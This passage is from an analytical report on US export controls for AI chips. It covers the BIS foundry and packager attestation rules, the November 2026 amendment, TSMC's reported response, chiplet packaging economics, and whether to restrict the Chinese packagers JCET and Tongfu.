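The association also wanted to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count, since they do nothing electrically and only help the foundry process the wafer evenly. BIS had told companies to count "both active and passive" transistors when they use design software, which doesn't fully clarify whether dummy transistors count. The association also argued that companies that only test chips should not be eligible for the list, because they can't verify what went into a package. Several companies that BIS approved, including Ardentec and KESM, are mainly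 testing businesses.

The association's request about subsidiaries is harder to accept. The rule does not specify whether approval of a parent company extends to its subsidiaries. The association wanted BIS to confirm that it does, and to accept a parent's attestation even for a packaging site in a D:5 country. Amkor, for example, has a plant in Shanghai. The rule bars foundries from relying on packages they assemble in China, but it contains no such limit for approved OSATs. If BIS excludes Chinese-owned plants in Malaysia because Beijing might pressure their owners, it has at least as much reason to worry about an American-owned plant in Shanghai.

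The basic argument for the rule holds despite these objections. Before 2025, the system depended on the honesty of the customer, who had the most to gain from lying. BIS instead relied on a few dozen companies that would risk a very large legitimate business by helping a smuggler, and it asked them about things they could mostly check themselves. The authorized-designer route is weaker because BIS again relies on designers' own statements. A Chinese company that concealed its ownership of a Taiwanese design firm could still use this route unless the foundry's vetting found the connection.

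### Delay and doubt

BIS originally planned to tighten the authorized-designer route on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would count as authorized only if it had applied to join the approved list, and the status would lapse 180 days after it applied. Days before the change, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the deadline to 31 December 2026. BIS said designers needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

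It was also unclear how far BIS was enforcing the rule. The presumption matters only if an AI chip needs a licence for its destination. Chips going to China needed one under the controls of 2022 and 2023. For most other countries, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a lack of clarity from then on about which elements of the plan were still valid. A foundry sending dies to Malaysia could reasonably have argued that it needed no licence, even if it had to presume the dies were AI chips.

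### The November 2026 amendment

BIS settled much of this on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, but it also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways to rebut the foundry presumption. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

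A designer can no longer rely on attestations from foundries and packagers if it is located in certain countries or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists these as the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these last five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it now requires a licence to send them AI chips, except for companies with American headquarters or parents.

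이 describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. The arithmetic above shows why that could work. Two of the 16 entities that BIS added to the Entity List alongside the original foundry rule were in Singapore. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the Singapore government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws.

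A hypothetical Malaysian company has designed a laptop processor with 25 billion transistors, about as many as Apple's M3. TSMC makes the die on a 5-nanometre process, and ASE packages it in Taiwan. The company is not on the list of approved designers, and it can't be authorized because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5.

Before 19 November, ASE could attest that the package had 25 billion transistors, below the limit of 30 billion. That rebutted the presumption, so TSMC and ASE could treat the processor as an ordinary chip. Since 19 November, the same attestation has had no effect. TSMC must presume that the processor is a data-centre AI chip, and sending those to Malaysia now requires a licence. The designer can apply to join the approved list, wait for someone to get a licence, or move to an older process such as 28 nanometres, which would make the chip slower and much larger.

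| Designer of a 25-billion-transistor chip | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, on the approved list | Own datasheet | Own datasheet |
| Unlisted Taiwanese firm, authorized | Own datasheet, with reports to BIS | The same, but it must apply for approval by the end of 2026 |
| Unlisted Malaysian firm | Transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | BIS approval as a designer, or a licence |
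| Chinese firm | Transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | A licence |

### First effects

Accounts of TSMC's response come mainly from one Reuters story, carried in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC had called a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. According to Reuters, the Financial Times had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations.

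According to the same two people, TSMC's guidance limits Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The foundry presumption doesn't cover flat-transistor chips at 28 nanometres, so TSMC seems to be going further than the rule requires. It is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the US and Europe.

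Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC could have given this access without breaking the 2025 rule, because a Chinese design with fewer than 30 billion transistors could pass with an attestation. The account suggests that the attestations had left China a useful supply of advanced dies.

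Closing that source hurts companies that have nothing to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that the new rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. A television chip on a single 16-nanometre die can't physically reach 30 billion transistors, yet a Chinese designer now needs a licence for it. BIS could let these chips through at little risk by exempting single-die packages on the older processes. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

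The amendment also leaves the approved packagers with much less to decide, because they can no longer clear chips for the designers that worry BIS most, and most designers in allied countries can vouch for themselves. The packagers' attestations may matter more again in 2027, when small firms in places like Taiwan and Europe start to lose their authorized status. A start-up that missed the December deadline, or whose 180 days ran out before BIS decided, could still send its chip to ASE or Amkor, which would count its transistors.

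## JCET, Tongfu and the dispute over Chinese packaging

The approved list can keep dies from Taiwan or South Korea from reaching Chinese packagers. But SMIC can make a die for Huawei in China and send it to a Chinese packager without anyone having to sign an attestation. Analysts disagree about whether the US should try to stop this, and much of the debate is about two Chinese packagers, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics.

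### What the two companies can do

JCET is the largest chip packager in mainland China and the third-largest in the world. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* puts its share at about 12% of the world market and more than 35% of the Chinese market. Tongfu is somewhat smaller. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* puts its expected 2026 revenue at 32.3 billion yuan, compared with 43.8 billion for JCET.

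Both companies work on 2.5D packaging and on chiplets, small dies designed to be combined in one package. The evidence for volume production is much weaker than their announcements suggest. In April 2026, TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) cited a Chinese press report that JCET was speeding up mass production of XDFOI, its chiplet process, but gave no volumes. DIGITIMES's *News tagged JCET*, a list of stories about the company, records that in August JCET completed trial production of through-silicon vias 1.5 microns wide and 17 microns deep. Their depth-to-width ratio is 11.3 to one, above the ten-to-one threshold in the December 2024 tool controls. JCET therefore has access to a Chinese or imported machine that can etch such holes, but a trial run is little evidence of cost or yield.

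Tongfu's volume is better documented, because AMD discloses what it buys from the plants it sold to Tongfu. AMD builds many of its processors from chiplets, so Tongfu has experience joining dies. But most of these processors connect their dies through an ordinary substrate, without HBM or a silicon interposer. TSMC packages AMD's MI300X accelerator, which needs both. Liao also relays reports that Tongfu's Malaysian plant has passed validation, a step that comes before volume production, for packaging a 3-nanometre product with several dies.

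SJ Semiconductor, which JCET and SMIC founded in 2014, has the clearest record in 2.5D packaging of any Chinese company. According to TrendForce, it held about 85% of China's 2.5D market in 2024 and about 8% of the world's. If both figures use the same definition, all other Chinese packagers together had about 1.4% of the world market. SJ Semiconductor's revenue rose from 1.6 billion yuan in 2022 to 6.5 billion in 2025. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that chiplet packaging grew from 5.3% of the company's revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025. This is good evidence that the company produces at scale, though a single unnamed customer provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2025.

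### JCET's expansion

JCET is trying to catch up, and in June 2026 it announced a 7.8 billion yuan (about $1.15 billion) plant in Shanghai. *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company wants to expand its "high-end" packaging capacity faster. JCET plans to finish the first phase, including the building and its equipment, in the second half of 2028. *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026) lists AI computing, high-density memory and car electronics among the intended uses. JCET has not disclosed the product mix or the capacity, so nobody outside the company can say how many accelerators the plant could package.

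The Shanghai plant is only part of JCET's expansion. DIGITIMES reports that the company raised its 2026 capital spending to 10 billion yuan, prepared to sell 6.5 billion yuan of new shares, and signed an agreement with the city of Wuxi for a packaging project that includes 2.5D. It is also reorganising its two South Korean factories to serve AI customers. JCET had revenue of 38.9 billion yuan and net profit of 1.57 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *JCET Group (600584) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Its capital spending for 2026 is therefore about a quarter of its 2025 revenue and more than six times its 2025 net profit.

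Many people in the Chinese industry think packaging now limits the supply of AI chips. A Chinese securities report from March 2026 argued that packaging and testing "will determine the upper limit of computing power supply". *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) also identifies packaging as the bottleneck. JCET's net profit rose 79% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue rose only 5%, according to Quartr's *JCET Group (600584) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which is consistent with customers competing for capacity.

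But securities firms have an interest in promoting packaging shares, and higher profits don't show that packaging is the scarcest input. Chinese chipmakers are short of HBM too, and a packager can't finish an accelerator without it. SJ Semiconductor's growth also suggests that Chinese companies can expand packaging faster than HBM production.

### Using more silicon to make up for older silicon

Packaging matters to China partly because it offers a way around the limits on its foundries. TSMC's 5-nanometre process can fit about 1.5 times as many transistors in a given area as its 7-nanometre process, so the H100's design would need more silicon at 7 nanometres:

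- Area: 814 × 138 ÷ 91 ≈ 1,234 square millimetres.

That is too large for a single die, but a packager can join two dies of 617 square millimetres each. Huawei joins two dies in a similar way in the Ascend 910C. The method works less well with much older processes. At 16 nanometres, the design would need about 3,870 square millimetres, or at least five dies of the largest printable size. These would fill nine-tenths of the largest package that TSMC mass-produces, leaving little room for memory.

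Splitting a design into smaller dies helps with yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Suppose a wafer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A single 1,234-square-millimetre die, if anyone could print it, would escape them 29% of the time. For each half-sized die the figure is 54%, and technicians can test the dies first and join only the good ones. (Real yields are higher, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.)

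Assembly failures then offset some of the gain. To build a 910C, a packager has to attach ten expensive parts, eight of them HBM stacks. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time and a failure ruins the package, about 90% of packages work. At 95% per attachment, only about 60% do. A company that started 100,000 packages at the lower rate would scrap about 320,000 HBM stacks, which are in short supply.

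Older transistors also use more power. TSMC advertises its 5-nanometre process as using about 30% less power than its 7-nanometre process at the same speed. If that saving applied to all of the H100's 700 watts, a 7-nanometre equivalent would draw 1,000 watts. The real difference would be smaller because the memory uses part of the power, but on this estimate 100,000 accelerators would need up to 30 megawatts more, plus extra cooling. China can meet this extra demand if it has enough electricity.

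Bandwidth is harder to recover. Circuits on one die exchange data over very short wires, while circuits on separate dies have to send it across a link that the packager builds. Nvidia says the link between the two dies in a Blackwell chip carries 10 terabytes per second, about three times the H100's memory bandwidth. If the link is much slower, software has to keep the dies' work separate, or one die sits idle until data arrives from the other. Adding processor dies also doesn't increase memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, with memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, would take about 38 milliseconds to read the 30-billion-parameter model from the first section, roughly twice as long as the H100. Doubling its processor dies would leave that time unchanged unless Huawei also added HBM.

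Packaging can therefore make up for about one process generation, at a price in power and memory. It can't make up for several.

### Designing out and designing around

The best-known case against restricting Chinese packaging comes from trade researchers at CSIS. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (2024) argue that controls give China an incentive to "design out" American technology, by buying an equivalent from a Chinese company or a third country, or to "design around" it, by developing something that makes the controlled technology unnecessary. Their main example of designing around is the use of chiplets to avoid needing the newest lithography machines.

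They think packaging suits this strategy because it works at the scale of microns rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, so the tools are easier to develop and more companies sell them. China also starts with a large conventional packaging industry, and the United States has no great lead to defend. They argue that as Chinese buyers turn elsewhere, American companies lose revenue that would have paid for research, and Washington loses leverage and information about what China is buying. They recommend investing in American packaging, including through a $1.6 billion federal research programme. In a 2022 report on bringing the industry back to the United States, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had also treated packaging as a gap to fill with subsidies.

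Whitney and colleagues disclose that two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the CSIS report. Applied Materials sells equipment that packaging controls could cover. The report's evidence therefore needs checking, though the funding doesn't make its argument wrong.

The technical claim is partly right. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, a column by Reinsch, says that packages of less capable chips can "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Such packages can match an older leading chip's transistor count, as the arithmetic above shows, but not its efficiency, and Nvidia joins dies too. Whitney and colleagues are more careful. They concede that few Chinese chiplet designs had become products by October 2024 and that Amkor and ASE were still technically ahead of JCET and Tongfu. They report that JCET had confirmed it could package 5-nanometre chips, but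 a company can package a 5-nanometre die without being able to make one. Some analysts they cite expected Chinese companies to adopt such packaging widely within one to three years, and SJ Semiconductor's growth suggests the forecast was reasonable.

Whitney and colleagues have weaker evidence that the controls caused the progress. One main example is a 232-layer storage chip that the Chinese memory company YMTC made by bonding wafers directly. Apple had planned to use YMTC's chips before the October 2022 controls and dropped the plan afterwards, so YMTC must have built much of its expertise earlier. Another example, the Jasminer X4, is a real product, but it is a cryptocurrency-mining chip and a long way from an AI accelerator with HBM. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that Beijing had identified packaging as an opportunity before October 2022. The controls probably sped up an effort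 that China would have made anyway.

American toolmakers haven't lost market share in packaging so far. CSET found that US companies' share of the world market for advanced packaging tools rose by 28 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 65%. Japan had 15% and China 7%. A year later, CSET reported that China had lost some share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools in 2025. These are shares of world sales, so heavy spending by companies such as TSMC could hide a shift to domestic suppliers inside China. Still, the figures don't fit the prediction that the controls would make American companies lose their lead in packaging tools within a few years.

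### AMD's permanent licence

Tongfu poses a different problem because it acquired some of its American technology long before the controls. In 2016 AMD sold it 85% of two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, traced the terms through Chinese regulatory filings. China's national chip fund provided about three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, which looked at the time like a routine restructuring.

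The plants came with a licence to AMD's packaging technology. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and it will continue even if AMD sells its remaining 15%. Tongfu's joint ventures can use the technology only at Suzhou and Penang, but for any customer. In a passage about the former AMD plants, one of the filings named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important Tongfu customer. But Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether Penang packages Huawei's Ascend chips.

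Wilcox correctly argues that export controls can't recall this technology, because they govern the movement of goods and the transfer took place nine years before BIS created its list of approved packagers. But the licence covers only what AMD owned and used in its packaging business, which Wilcox describes as foundational processes. It doesn't include TSMC's methods for attaching HBM, and Tongfu can't legally take the licensed technology to its other plants, although engineers can take their experience anywhere. The US can also still restrict the new machines, spare parts and dies that a plant needs.

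AMD's dependence on Tongfu is a bigger obstacle. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. Wilcox believes that no other supplier could take over this volume, though the study gives no capacity figures to support that. The foundry rule hasn't forced AMD to leave, because AMD, as an approved designer, can vouch for its own ordinary processors. But accelerators sent to the Penang plant would need the licence that BIS has required since November 2026 for AI chips going to Malaysia, because the plant's majority owner is Chinese.

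### Whether to restrict Chinese packagers

As of April 2026, Tongfu was on no US export control list, according to Wilcox. JCET's status is less well documented. Coverage of its 2026 expansion mentions no listing, which suggests but doesn't confirm that it too can buy most American equipment. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies and put CXMT and YMTC back on it in June 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself create an export licence requirement.

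BIS could put both packagers on the Entity List. Suppliers would then need licences to provide them with American tools, parts and software, and JCET would find it harder to equip its new plants. Consistency is another argument for listing JCET. BIS has had SJ Semiconductor, which JCET co-founded, on the Entity List since December 2020, according to FEOC Platform's copy of the record, and leaving JCET off gives Chinese chip designers an obvious alternative.

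SJ Semiconductor is also the best evidence against listing. Its revenue quadrupled in the three years to 2025 while it was on the list. It might have grown faster otherwise, but the listing didn't keep it out of 2.5D packaging. Work could also move from listed companies to others. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, describes an effort that now includes specialist packagers and start-ups. In congressional testimony on chipmaking tools, McGuire (2025) argued that entity-based measures "alone cannot keep pace" with China and that the US needs country-wide restrictions. Listing Tongfu would also hurt AMD immediately, while any effect on Huawei would depend on work that nobody has documented.

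A country-wide control on packaging tools would avoid the need to chase companies one by one. Judging by CSET's figures, it could be more effective than Whitney and colleagues allow, since American and Japanese companies together hold 80% of the market. But CSET counts only tools derived from chipmaking, such as etching and deposition machines, and leaves out the machines that bond dies together. In bonding, the Dutch company Besi says it has 74% of the market for the most precise die-placement tools. Its main competitors are in Singapore.

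If the US tightened its December 2024 tool controls alone, Chinese packagers could buy more from Japan and the Netherlands, which are exempt. Washington would therefore need its allies' cooperation, but their companies have a lot to lose. TrendForce (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that three Japanese toolmakers' combined chipmaking equipment sales to China fell by nearly 20%, while assembly and packaging tools continued to support growth for Japanese suppliers.

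They could also buy equipment from Chinese suppliers. The market research firm Yole Group estimates that those suppliers met over 30% of domestic demand in 2025 for deposition, etching and wafer-thinning equipment. Those suppliers are further behind in hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly without solder. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) describes much of the new Chinese packaging equipment, including hybrid bonding tools from Naura, as in early validation. That makes hybrid bonding a better target for export controls than etching. But standard 2.5D packages use solder bumps, so controlling hybrid bonding tools would mainly slow China's next generation of packages and leave today's accelerators unaffected.

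Materials might give allies more lasting leverage, because a packager can use a machine for years but needs a new substrate for every package. Companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea earn 88% of the world's revenue from advanced substrates, according to Whitney and colleagues. The US has a small share, so it would again depend on other governments. Those governments would have to distinguish substrates for AI chips from those for ordinary processors. China is also already investing in its own suppliers.

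Leaving Chinese packagers unrestricted would protect AMD's supply and American toolmakers' sales. It would also add little to China's output of AI chips while HBM is the tighter limit. But the packagers would keep any machines they bought in the meantime. If CXMT solves its yield problems in 2028, JCET could already have a new plant ready for CXMT's memory, and a ban on new equipment would come too late.

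On this evidence, listing JCET and Tongfu is the weakest option, because it would certainly hurt AMD and SJ Semiconductor's growth makes the benefit doubtful. A narrow control on tools has a better case, but only if Japan and the Netherlands join and it comes soon. JCET plans to install the first equipment in Shanghai by the second half of 2028, so a joint control in 2027 could still change which equipment it installs there.
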